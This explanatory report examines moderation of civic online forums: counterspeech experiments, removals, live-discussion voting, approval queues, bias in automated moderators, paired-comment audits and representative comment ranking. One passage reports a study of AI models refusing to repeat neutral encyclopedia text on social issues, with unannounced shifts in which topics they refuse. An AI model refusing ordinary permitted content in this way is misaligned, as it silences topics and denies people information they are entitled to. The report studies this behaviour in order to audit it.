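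Replies to someone who has already posted something hostile have less predictable effects. Researchers call replies that challenge hateful content counterspeech, and they usually study replies from other users rather than from moderators. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a research review, finds that some studies report less hate afterwards and more confidence among targets and bystanders, while others report that the replies provoke more hate.

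*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) tested standard and AI-written replies on 2,664 Twitter/X users who had posted hateful content. The researchers randomly assigned the users to five groups, one of which received no reply. The other four received either an appeal to empathy or a warning about consequences, in the form of a standard text or a reply that Llama 3 tailored to the post. One standard warning was that hate speech could damage the user's reputation. The researchers then tracked the users for two weeks.

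| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Average number of later hateful posts | Change in toxicity of users' posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Standard appeal to empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Tailored appeal to empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Standard warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

After adjusting for differences between users, the researchers found that the standard warning reduced hateful posts by about one per person compared with no reply. People who received the tailored warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts on average than those who received the standard one. Compared with no reply, the tailored appeal to empathy made people less likely to delete their post.

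The evidence for a backfire is only suggestive. Four of the 18 comparisons in the main analysis are statistically significant at the 5% level, and about one would be significant by chance if no reply had any effect. The effects are also not all in the same direction. People who received the tailored appeal to empathy wrote fewer hateful posts than people who received no reply, although this difference could be due to chance.

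The experiment also differs from moderation in a town forum. The replies came from accounts that posed as ordinary users, with unisex names and harmless posts about sunsets. A stranger on Twitter/X can only warn people about their reputation, while a forum's moderator can tell them what will happen if they break the rules again. Bär and colleagues suggest that users may have recognised the tailored replies as AI-written and resented them. With an openly labelled AI moderator, users would at least not feel deceived.

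Later work suggests that the type of tailoring matters. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 ways of generating replies to toxic comments in political communities on Reddit. Crowd workers rated some replies as more suitable and persuasive when the model had seen the conversation and some of the user's earlier comments. Several of the more elaborate methods, including some that fine-tuned the model on other data, made the replies worse.

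Bär and colleagues measured what people did after a reply, while Cima and colleagues measured what onlookers thought of it. Until someone shows that tailored warnings change behaviour in a forum, a short standard warning is the safer choice, because organisers can check its wording in advance and everyone who breaks the same rule gets the same message. A clarifying question still has to refer to the comment, since a standard one would be useless.

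### Removing comments and suspending people

After a removal, someone may behave better because of the sanction or because they have calmed down. Srinivasan and colleagues separated these explanations using the delay before r/changemyview moderators acted, which exceeded two hours in about 40% of cases.

Suppose a member breaks a rule at noon, posts again at two, has the noon comment removed at three, and posts once more at four. The researchers compared the comments posted just before and after the removal, then made the same comparison for a similar member whose rule-breaking comment stayed up slightly longer. If only the first member's comments improved after the three-hour mark, the removal was probably the reason.

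After a removal, people were less likely to break a rule in their next comment, both in the thread where the breach had happened (1,139 matched pairs) and in other threads (775 pairs). The researchers found no convincing evidence that removal reduced swearing, made people more persuasive or increased their involvement.

The design can detect only immediate effects on people who kept posting. Members who had a comment removed were somewhat more likely to leave the forum than other members, and nobody knows how many of them would have become good contributors. Moderators also usually explained the removal and how to appeal, so the explanation may have helped as much as the deletion. A forum that deletes comments without explanation may not see the same result.

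Even after a removal, people broke rules more often in the original thread than elsewhere. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore ask whether moderators should sometimes ban a person temporarily from that thread alone. Such a ban would suit the angry resident if an argument with one neighbour got out of hand, because she could still explain the parking problem in another thread.

Removal can protect bystanders even if it doesn't reform anyone, because an insult that nobody sees cannot start a quarrel. But if the moderator deletes the resident's whole comment, other people also lose her information about the clinic. The moderator could instead hold the comment and ask her to edit out the word "liars". This protects the councillors while she edits and keeps the information.

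The evidence on suspensions is mixed. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a study of the streaming site Twitch in which spam by other users increased after moderators banned a spammer, but by much less than in comparable periods without a ban. This suggests that bans can restrain bystanders. On Wikipedia, temporary blocks had no significant effect on editors' later activity. Spam is easy to recognise, however. When a forum bans someone for suspected bad faith, bystanders who believe the person was sincere may conclude that the forum punishes dissent.

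A short suspension makes sense when someone keeps breaking a clear rule after milder responses have failed. A permanent ban should need stronger evidence, because the forum can't easily correct a mistake. The moderator could suspend the lobbyist's false accounts and leave him one verified account, so that he loses his nineteen extra votes but can still argue against the bus lane.

### Who decides in a live discussion

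Participants in a spoken discussion can't wait two hours for a moderator. When Stanford's software flags a speaker, or a participant reports someone as abusive or off-topic, the software polls everyone except the speaker and whoever made the report, as Gelauff and colleagues explain. It passes the result to a human supervisor, who can enter the room unseen, read the transcript and listen to recordings before deciding what to do. In the 2020 version that Stanford HAI described, the listeners' vote was enough to cut someone off, so eight drivers in a room of ten could have silenced the only bus user without breaking any rule.

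The new arrangement protects a lone dissenter better, as long as the supervisor doesn't simply follow the poll. It is slower, but the delay does limited harm because each turn lasts only 45 seconds by default. Short turns reduce C_miss in the cost formula, which makes it reasonable to wait for more evidence.

Participants still make many other decisions themselves. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports on a deliberation about climate and energy with 962 Americans in 104 groups. It calls the platform "AI-Assisted" because the platform polls the group at crucial points instead of letting the AI decide. For example, the group moves to the next topic when more than half of those who respond to a poll agree, with at least two votes in favour. If they never agree, the software moves the group on by the time the topic has run 20% over. Participants rated the platform at least as highly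 as people had rated events with human moderators. Those ratings cover the whole experience, so they don't show whether the platform treats disruptive speakers fairly.

Voting on the agenda is also less risky than voting on a person. A group that moves on too early loses a few minutes of discussion, while a group that wrongly silences someone loses that person's arguments and may frighten others. The platform's designers were right to let participants vote to change the topic but not to silence a speaker.

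### Approval before or after display

In a comment-and-vote system, organisers also have to decide whether comments should appear before anyone has checked them. Polis allows either. The Computational Democracy Project recommends strict moderation, where comments need approval before they appear. It recommends this especially when organisers embed Polis in their own website, because permissive moderation lets anyone display profanity there.

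Strict moderation also saves participants' time. If 100 of 1,000 comments are gibberish or duplicates, someone who votes on 40 comments will waste about four votes on them. In a conversation with thousands of participants, a few hours of checking can prevent thousands of useless votes.

The main drawback is delay. If half the participants vote on the first day and don't return, a comment the owner approves on the second day can reach only the other half. Early comments from the organisers would not have this problem.

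Strict moderation also gives the forum's owner a lot of power. In the bus-lane forum, the resident's claim that the council has already decided would wait in a queue controlled by the council. She wouldn't be told if it was rejected, and the council could reverse the rejection only by pasting her text back in as a new comment. The full data export includes rejected comments, and the Computational Democracy Project advises organisers to publish the export at the end. Outsiders could then discover unfair rejections, but only after the vote.

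Under permissive moderation, the resident's comment would appear at once, but so would a threat or somebody's home address. The share of participants who would see any particular comment depends on how many comments there are. If each person votes on 40 comments chosen at random from 1,000, about 4% of participants will see it, or about eight of the first 200. With only 50 comments, 80% would see it. These figures are rough because Polis chooses comments only semi-randomly.

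The formula supports treating comments differently depending on how much harm they could do before they are removed. Publishing someone's home address does immediate harm that later removal can't undo, so even a modest suspicion that a comment contains one justifies holding it for a human check. A dubious opinion about a bus lane does little harm in a few hours, and other participants can vote against it. The best arrangement would therefore be to publish ordinary comments at once and hold only those that might contain threats or private information.

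Polis requires owners to choose either permissive or strict moderation for the whole conversation, although they can switch between them. A council that uses Polis to consult on the bus lane could choose permissive moderation and check new comments several times a day. If it prefers strict moderation, it should ask someone independent of the council to approve comments within a few hours, using published criteria that don't depend on whether a comment criticises the council.

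## Whose speech automated moderation wrongly flags

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. ChatGPT-4's 18% rate on Twitter/X could mean that everyone faced the same risk of a false accusation. It could also mean that the model wrongly flagged 50% of the good-faith replies from a group that wrote one-fifth of them, and 10% of everyone else's. A forum would then lose that group's arguments far more often than other people's, and its organisers might never notice.

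### How bias enters

Most moderation models learn from comments that people have labelled, so they also learn the labellers' mistakes. In an early study, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that posts in widely used training collections were more likely to be labelled "toxic" or similar if they had features of African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. According to a research review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), models trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or if its author identified as African American.

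Labellers became less likely to call the tweets offensive when Sap and colleagues drew their attention to the dialect, so some had probably misread it. Prejudice also plays a part. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites later work showing that labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five datasets and found racial bias in all of them, so one bad dataset can't explain the pattern.

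Training data can also teach a model that the name of a group is a sign of abuse. If many abusive examples mention Muslims, the model may flag harmless comments that mention them too. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services wrongly flagged both replies that challenged hate and content related to Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hate expressed in coded language. In the bus-lane forum, such a service might flag a resident who says the lane would help Muslim families reach the mosque, but allow a sneer about "the sort of people who take the bus".

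People who describe racism face a similar problem, because they may have to repeat what someone said to them. Using posts from a neighbourhood social network, *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online by humans and machines* (Cinoo Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that five widely used moderation algorithms, including large language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism, as did human users. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who saw such a post suppressed took a more negative view of the community and their place in it, so a wrongful removal can discourage even people who have never posted.

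How much harm a biased toxicity score does depends on the threshold organisers set for action. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested an older toxicity model and found that it scored text in African American English 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as text in Standard American English. Suppose a sincere comment scores 0.40 in Standard American English and 0.72 in African American English. A removal threshold of 0.5 looks neutral but would remove only the African American English version, whereas a threshold of 0.3 would remove both versions and 0.8 would remove neither.

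### When the rules are the problem

A rule can restrict some people more than others even if a moderator applies it perfectly. According to guidelines reproduced in *Venire* (2024), r/changemyview's rule against rudeness covers hostility towards other members, but not offensive opinions or insults to public figures and institutions. Such a rule would let the angry resident call absent councillors "liars", but a rule that required respect for everybody would forbid it. Supporters of the lane have no quarrel with the council, so the stricter rule would rarely affect them.

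Automated moderation is especially likely to wrongly flag critics of a forum's organisers. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), a study of the criteria Reddit communities apply in practice, reports that moderators in 34% of the communities had removed more than 80% of the comments containing the word "mod", short for moderator, and in 16% they had removed more than 90%. Some of these comments were surely abusive, and the percentages don't show how many. But the researchers also used chatbots to write 50 test comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them, and classifiers trained on many communities' past decisions flagged even those. An AI moderator trained on a council's past removals could similarly learn to flag comments because they contain the word "council".

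### Dialect and reclaimed words in newer models

Training language models to speak carefully about race doesn't stop them from reacting to dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research by Hofmann and colleagues in which models made fairly positive statements about African Americans when a prompt named their race, but negative judgements when only the dialect suggested it. The gap was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had more training on human feedback than older models. A forum that tests its AI moderator only on comments that name a race could therefore miss this bias.

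*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests six more recent models, of 14 to 70 billion parameters, and finds that they still favour Standard American English when continuing a text written in African American English. Grammar triggers this more than vocabulary does, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody". The test covers how models write, not what they flag, but it matters for a moderator that also summarises, because the model may rewrite a resident's African American English in Standard American English.

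Reclaimed slurs are a harder test, because the same word can insult a group or express its members' pride. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether eight AI systems could tell reclaimed uses from derogatory ones in 300 social-media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five people from the community concerned had labelled each post.

The systems agreed poorly with the labellers, with kappa, a measure of agreement in which zero is chance level, ranging from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, it was below zero for nearly every system. About 59% of the posts contained a reclaimed use, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only with extra definitions in the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, although its developers had built it to screen requests to chatbots, not posts.

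The extra definitions, which explained the difference between reclaimed and derogatory use, improved the results of four systems and worsened those of two. The other two systems don't accept such instructions. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved the most, but mainly because it became more lenient. Its average score fell for derogatory uses as well as reclaimed ones, so it would also miss more real insults.

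Newer systems may do better than these, but they would still lack information that the labellers had. The labellers assumed that each post's writer belonged to the group, while a moderator often doesn't know who the writer is. These slurs may be rare on a town forum, but old friends there will insult each other in fun, and the same words from a stranger could be an attack.

Models are better at identifying whom a comment is about than what type of hateful conduct it contains. In *To Jev or Not?* (2026), every model tested identified the group mentioned in a set of test sentences with a macro-F1 above 0.92. On another dataset, none scored above 0.54 at identifying the type of hateful conduct. Splitting the verdict into smaller questions improved results in 6 of 30 comparisons and made them worse in 11. It helped mainly where a model had been calling too many harmless texts hateful. Smaller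 questions are therefore still worth trying in a forum worried about false accusations, as long as the organisers check how much abuse the model then misses.

### Other languages and cultures

Moderation software often performs worse outside English, as Hartmann and colleagues note. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tests how well AI models, including GPT-5.1, detect hate speech in tweets in several languages. In every language, full automation would either remove a great deal of harmless content or miss a substantial share of the hate speech. Many false alarms were tweets that contained swearing or aggression but targeted no protected group. These made up an average of 38% of the tweets with the highest hate scores.

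Users may also understand the rules differently from the company that enforces them. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, asked Arab Facebook users for posts that the company had deleted and received 448, mostly about the conflict between Palestinians and Israelis. Ten Arab annotators judged each post. About 60% thought the posts broke none of Facebook's rules, and 71% saw no need to remove them.

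This result shows a wide gap between how Facebook read its rules and how the people affected by them did, but it doesn't prove that Facebook treated Arabic speakers worse than others. People were probably more likely to contribute posts whose removal had angered them, many annotators may have shared the writers' views, and the study has no matching sample of deleted posts in Hebrew or English. One cause of such differences in interpretation is a rule that targets a single word. Facebook used to ban posts containing "shahid", usually translated as "martyr", and in 2024 it said it had lifted the ban for posts that broke no other rule.

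A forum can give a model some of the cultural knowledge it lacks. For *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) worked with 22 members of the Hindu and Chakma minorities in Bangladesh to collect 132 examples of insensitive speech, with explanations of why each one hurt. When someone submits a new comment, software retrieves relevant examples and adds them to the prompt for GPT-4, which writes feedback on the comment. The examples made the feedback more accurate about cultural context. Fifteen people from majority and minority communities rated how useful the feedback was, and their ratings differed by ethnicity but not by religion.

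Mod-Guide helps a model notice harm it would otherwise miss, so on its own it would probably lead to more flags. To reduce false accusations, a forum would need examples of harmless comments that outsiders tend to misread, with explanations from people who write that way.

An AI moderator can also silence a topic by refusing to handle it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that checks for such refusals every two weeks. It asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, and runs the same text through OpenAI's moderation service. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, as OpenAI had announced.

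Other changes came without announcement. GPT-4.1 began refusing to repeat much more encyclopedia text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing to repeat text about abortion pills in early September. Repeating an encyclopedia is a different task from moderating a comment, but a model that won't repeat neutral text on a subject may also leave the subject out of a summary. The model's behavior could also change partway through a forum's consultation.

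### Different verdicts on the same comment

The choice of model can decide whether a comment stays up. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Most of the sentences combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, sometimes followed by a call to action. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences, so any difference between a system's average scores for two groups came from the groups' names.

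| System | Average score, hate towards "Christians" | Average score, hate towards "woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 |

Scores in the same column are hard to compare, because the systems use different scales and a forum could set a different threshold for each. Scores in the same row come from one system, so they are easier to compare. OpenAI's service scored hate aimed at Christians almost twice as high as the same sentences aimed at "woke people", while Mistral's scores barely differed. Many laws treat religion, but not being woke, as a protected characteristic, so a company might defend the gap. In a political forum, however, insults against woke people would stay up more often than insults against Christians.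 All these sentences were hateful, so the scores can show unequal protection from abuse but not wrongful flagging.

More recent models seem to agree with each other more often. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* finds that they usually give the same verdict on a post, and that 95% to 96% of a model's verdicts stay the same when its instructions become more or less detailed. When two models disagree, they have often applied different parts of the same policy. Gemma 4 labeled one post intolerant for its hostility to Christians, while Qwen 3.5 labeled it rude for its crude language. Human reviewers didn't consistently prefer one reading in such cases.

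Some disagreement between models is pure chance. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) explains that two models can be equally accurate on average, yet one can flag a comment that the other allows because of choices as trivial as the random numbers used to start their training. A forum that uses only one model cannot tell when a comment has been removed for this reason.

Agreement with a benchmark doesn't show which verdict is right. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) merged ten datasets and sorted every text into "safe" or "unsafe". Their model, SafePhi, scored a macro-F1 of 0.89, against 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.74 for Meta's Llama Guard. SafePhi had an advantage because it had trained on other texts from the same collection and could learn how that collection was labelled.

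Some of the labels are odd. The collection labels "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child" as unsafe. It also labels as unsafe a tweet reporting that police had fired tear gas as a crowd called for peace, because the researchers classed all protest tweets about the use of force that way. Llama Guard classified the tear-gas tweet as safe, and the benchmark counted this as an error. A forum that chose its moderator by such scores could get one that removes witnesses' reports of violence.

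People also disagree about which comments to remove. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared how the news site AOL's AI system and professional moderators judged ten uncivil comments. They disagreed on four, including both examples of hate speech. The AI let through one that a professional blocked and held back the other, which a professional approved. The company that runs the comment system also surveyed 863 registered users, who would have left the comments up in 66% of their decisions. The users agreed with the AI 65% of the time and with the professionals 54% of the time.

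Ten comments are too few to say who is generally stricter, and the users saw them without the surrounding discussion. Still, the study gives no reason to treat the professionals' verdicts as the truth. A forum can use disagreement by running two models and having a person review any comment they classify differently. This will catch many arbitrary verdicts, but not a prejudice that both models share.

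### Political viewpoint

Moderators of debate forums are often accused of political bias. *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, by Shen, Yoder and colleagues, tested one such accusation on Ravelry, a social network for knitters and other makers. Ravelry has a group for arguing about politics and religion, where most members are liberal, and conservatives complained that the human moderators picked on them. The researchers collected 350,376 posts that 3,320 people made between October 2007 and June 2017 and asked whether the moderators had targeted opinions or whether the two sides behaved differently.

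The researchers identified people with minority views from the "agree" and "disagree" tags that members attach to each other's posts. They measured conduct with software that sorted sentences by function, such as making a claim or reporting an experience. The three types most strongly associated with moderation were personal opinions, short exclamations, and questions that probed or dismissed someone's view. The researchers then compared people whose posts contained similar amounts of these three types.

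The odds that moderators would act against a post were still 5.7 times as high if its author held minority views. Shen and colleagues nevertheless call the effect small, because its standardised size (Cohen's d) is only 0.13. The two figures are compatible because moderation is rare. If moderators act on 4 in 1,000 posts by the majority, odds 5.7 times as high mean about 22 in 1,000 for the minority. Nearly all posts in both groups stay untouched, but a conservative's post is more than five times as likely to be struck through. The researchers call this negligible, which understates what it would mean to an active member.

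The moderators may have disliked conservative opinions, but there are other possible explanations. Moderators reviewed posts that members had flagged, and a liberal majority has more people with a motive to flag conservatives, so even a fair moderator would miss more breaches by liberals. This fits the complaints. Most people whose posts had been struck through accepted that they had broken a rule but objected that others had got away with the same thing. Rudeness may also attract "disagree" tags, in which case the measure of opinion partly reflects conduct. The group's rules, such as "Behave civilly", were also vague enough to allow unintentional bias.

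Evidence from Reddit more directly suggests bias among moderators. The University of Michigan's *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* describes research on more than a hundred communities, where comments were more likely to be removed if their politics opposed the moderators'. If this holds for moderators on both sides, it can't be because one side is always ruder. But people may be ruder in communities where they feel unwelcome, so comparing equally rude comments would be more convincing.

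Differences in conduct explain at least part of the gap in Twitter suspensions between supporters of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* (2024) summarises a study of 9,000 users during the 2020 US election. Trump supporters were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as Biden supporters, but they also shared many more links to untrustworthy sites. Tech Policy Press' *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* reports that the difference in sharing remains when only Republicans judge the sites, so it does not depend on liberal raters' views of which sites to trust.

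Sometimes researchers cannot check moderation for bias because they cannot see the removed comments. *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (Rajadesingan, 2026) compared comments on the *New York Times* website before and after the newspaper introduced AI-assisted moderation in 2017. In a sample of 120,000 comments on social issues, the share that software rated as inflammatory barely changed, from 30.5% to 29.4%. Overall quality also stayed about the same. But the newspaper does not release rejected comments, so outsiders cannot tell whether the AI began to reject more comments from one political side.

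### Why removal rates alone don't prove bias

Suppose opponents and supporters of the bus lane each post 1,000 comments, and opponents break the rules more often. The moderator catches 90% of each side's breaches and wrongly removes 5% of each side's acceptable comments.

| | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that break a rule | 100 | 40 |
| Breaches removed | 90 | 36 |
| Acceptable comments wrongly removed | 45 of 900 | 48 of 960 |
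| Total removed | 135 | 84 |

Opponents lose 61% more comments than supporters, although the moderator is equally accurate for both sides. Equal totals can be just as misleading. If the moderator wrongly removed 99 of the supporters' acceptable comments instead of 48, each side would lose 135 comments, but the supporters' false-positive rate would be 10.3%, about twice that of opponents.

Organisers should therefore compare false-positive rates for each side, and the share of each side's breaches that the moderator misses. They need a random sample of all comments, including those that nobody flagged, or they will repeat the problem on Ravelry. Reviewers should judge the sample without seeing the moderator's verdicts or the writers' names. A comment often reveals its writer's side, so having reviewers from both sides and reporting their judgements separately helps, much as the Twitter study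 did with Republican raters.

This comparison does not test whether the rules themselves are fair. If the forum bans criticism of the council, the council's opponents will break that rule more often, and an audit will show that the moderator enforces it accurately. Organisers have to justify the rule on other grounds.

### Testing a moderator with paired comments

A forum can test its moderator for bias before opening by giving it pairs of comments that differ in only one respect. The test requires no data about anybody's race, religion or politics. The table gives examples for the bus-lane forum.

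| What changes | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | "Nobody asked anybody on this street." | "Ain't nobody asked nobody on this street." |
| Group | "As a Catholic, I'd like a later bus on Fridays." | "As a Muslim, I'd like a later bus on Fridays." |
| Political side | "I'm sick of hearing from people who support this lane." | "I'm sick of hearing from people who oppose this lane." |
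| Target of criticism | "The bus company misled us about parking." | "The council misled us about parking." |

The organisers can run the test in five steps:

1. Collect about 200 sincere comments that the forum should accept, including angry ones and requests for evidence.
2. Write a second version of each that changes only the chosen feature.
3. Ask people who speak the dialect, belong to the group or hold the opinion whether both versions sound natural and mean the same.
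4. Submit the two versions separately to the complete system, with the same thread, prompt and threshold that the forum will use.
5. Report the false-positive rate for each version, and count the pairs in which only one version drew a flag.

Paired messages that differ in more than dialect can give a false result. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined a popular set of tweets in African American English paired with "translations" into standard English. The translators had also corrected punctuation and removed emoticons, and in more than 10% of pairs the original contained more swear words than the translation. A moderator that flagged only the original might have been reacting to the swearing. Harvey and colleagues also found that Amazon's shopping chatbot gave worse answers to people who wrote in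 less privileged dialects, and that typing errors widened the gap. Both versions in a pair should therefore contain the same errors.

Opinions and complaints make better political pairs than factual claims do. "The study shows that the lane will shorten journeys" and "The study shows that the lane will lengthen journeys" can't both be true, so a moderator may rightly treat them differently.

Suppose the dialect test produces these results:

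| | Dialect version flagged | Dialect version accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard version flagged** | 8 | 2 |
| **Standard version accepted** | 16 | 174 |

The false-positive rate is 5% for standard English (10 of 200) and 12% for the dialect (24 of 200). McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this difference. It leaves out the 182 pairs with matching verdicts and uses the other 18, in 16 of which only the dialect version was flagged. If dialect had no effect, these 18 pairs would split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 2 would occur only about once in 760 tests. A forum that checks 20 features should expect about one to look significant at the usual 5% level by luck alone, so it should repeat any worrying result with new pairs.

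The same method works for comments that do break the rules. If the moderator catches an insult to Catholics but misses the same insult to Muslims, it protects one group better than the other. Fasching and Lelkes built their sentences from interchangeable parts, and a forum can do the same to test many groups with little effort. However, sentences built this way sound less like the comments real residents write.

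Passing the test doesn't guarantee fairness, because real comments differ in several ways at once and organisers may not think to test the feature that causes wrongful flags. The forum should therefore also review a sample of real comments during the discussion. Polis groups participants by how they vote on comments, so organisers there could compare wrongful flags across political sides without asking anyone how they vote in elections.

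If the test finds a gap, raising the threshold may narrow it, but the moderator will then miss more abuse. A better first step is to stop the AI from acting alone on the affected comments and send its flags to someone who knows the dialect or community. The organisers can then try a different model, a narrower rule or examples from the people affected. They should repeat the test after each change and also at regular intervals, because the model's supplier may have changed it without telling them.

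## Keeping minority views in the discussion

A view can disappear from a forum even if nobody removes a comment. Suppose the bus-lane forum receives 300 comments and lists them by popularity. The angry resident's comment about driving her father to the clinic comes 140th, and few people scroll that far. A moderator then merges it with "Shoppers need that parking space", because both defend the same space. Everyone who votes for the merged comment now seems to be defending the shops. Finally, an AI's one-page summary for the council mentions parking but leaves out the clinic and her claim that the council has already decided.

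An audit of wrongful flags would find no mistake here, because nobody flagged her. The merger is the easiest of these losses to prevent. A moderator should treat two comments as duplicates only if they give the same reason and reach the same conclusion. Losses from ranking and summarising are harder to prevent, because a short list or summary has to leave most comments out.

### A guaranteed place for large groups

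Justified representation requires that every large enough group with a shared view have at least one member who approves of a selected item. Election theorists devised the rule for choosing committees, and *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applied it to lists of comments.

Let n be the number of participants and k the number of comments the forum shows. The rule is:

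in any group of at least n/k people who all approve of some common comment, at least one member must approve of a comment shown

Suppose 100 people vote and the forum shows five comments, so a group needs 100 ÷ 5 = 20 members to qualify. The forum picks the five most popular comments, and 24 people approve of none of them.

| Comment | Approvals | Approvals among those 24 people |
|---|---|---|
| Scrap the lane | 58 | 0 |
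| Run the lane only at rush hour | 52 | 0 |
| Give the shops a loading bay | 47 | 0 |
| Publish the traffic study | 41 | 0 |
| Lower the speed limit | 35 | 0 |
| Keep a parking space for the clinic (not shown) | 21 | 21 |

The list breaks the rule because 21 people agree on the clinic comment but approve of nothing on the list. The forum can fix this by replacing the speed limit comment with the clinic comment. If everyone who likes the lower speed limit also likes one of the other four comments, 97 people will then approve of at least one comment on the list.

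Finding the best list that obeys the rule can take too much computing in a large forum, so Revel and colleagues used a shortcut:

1. Find the comment with the most approvals among people who don't yet have an approved comment on the list. If at least n/k of them approve of it, add it.
2. Cross off everyone who approves of it.
3. Repeat until no comment has enough approvals among the people left.
4. Fill the remaining places by the forum's usual score, such as popularity.

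In the example, the software first adds "Scrap the lane" and crosses off 58 people. The clinic comment has the most support among the other 42, so it comes next. If no other comment has 20 approvals among the 21 people left, the software fills the last three places by popularity. It can't run out of places, because each comment it adds in the first step crosses off at least 20 of the 100 people.

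The guarantee is weak. The original list would have passed if only 19 people had approved of the clinic comment. It would also have passed if 20 had approved of it and one of them had also approved of "Scrap the lane", because a group needs only one satisfied member and the other 19 would be too few to qualify as a group of their own.

The rule also doesn't account for how much larger than n/k a group is. Revel and colleagues describe 60 people who approve of one set of ten comments and 40 who approve of a different ten. A list of the ten most popular comments would include none that the 40 approve of. Justified representation would guarantee them at least one place, but their proportional share would be four.

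The order of comments also matters because many people read only the first few. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes proportional rankings, which are designed to represent groups fairly no matter how far down the list a reader stops. A group with a fifth of the participants should have about one comment in the top five and two in the top ten, as long as its members agree on that many. For a forum that shows a long list, this is a better aim than guaranteeing the group one place somewhere on it.

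### Results on comments about campus protests

Revel and colleagues, who work at Meta, tested the rule on comments that Americans had written in two Remesh sessions about campus protests, each with about 300 participants. For each of ten questions, they used three methods to select eight comments, with and without the rule. They counted a person as unrepresented if that person approved of none of the eight.

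| Comments ranked by | Lists that obeyed the rule anyway | Unrepresented without the rule | Unrepresented with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 30% | 18% | 5% |
| Lowest approval rate among left, centre and right | 50% | 15% | 4% |
| Software's rating of the text | 100% | 4% | 2% |

The reported overall average is 14% without the rule and 4% with it, but the table's three figures for discussions without the rule average about 12%.

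The second row shows that bridging doesn't guarantee representation. A comment can appeal to moderates on the left, in the centre and on the right while the same people in each group keep missing out. The software in the third row rated comments for qualities such as compassion, reasoning, respect and personal story, and represented more people without using any votes. But Revel and colleagues warn that this result may be partly an artefact. Participants had voted on only a few comments each, so Remesh predicted the rest of their votes. It may have predicted more agreement with longer comments, which the software also rated highly.

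The rule can force a forum to show lower-scoring comments. In the worst case, applying it to a list of ten comments chosen for approval across groups could cut the list's total score to a tenth. But the loss is limited when opinions fall into a few camps and each camp agrees on at least one comment. With two such camps and five places, the forum can reserve one place for each camp and give the other three to the highest-scoring comments, which alone have at least three-fifths of the original list's score.

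The actual losses were small. Without the rule, total scores averaged 5% higher for popularity, 6% higher for approval across groups and 18% higher for the text ratings. The 18% difference was avoidable because the text-based lists already satisfied the rule before the shortcut changed them. A forum should therefore check whether its list already satisfies the rule before changing it.

The researchers re-ranked old comments, so nobody took part in a discussion that used the new lists. The results show that more people would have found a comment they agreed with, but not that others would have read it or taken it seriously.

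### How fake accounts can claim a place

Justified representation counts accounts, so enough fake ones can also secure a place for a comment. Suppose the lobbyist adds 25 fake accounts to the 100 real voters. The threshold rises to 125 ÷ 5 = 25, and his accounts meet it exactly. If they all approve of one comment and nothing else, the forum has to show that comment. Under a plain popularity ranking, 25 votes would not have been enough, because the fifth comment on the list had 35.

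In general, a manipulator needs n ÷ (k − 1) false accounts, where n is the number of real voters and k is the number of comments shown. Showing more comments therefore makes the attack easier. With eight comments instead of five, 15 accounts would be enough.

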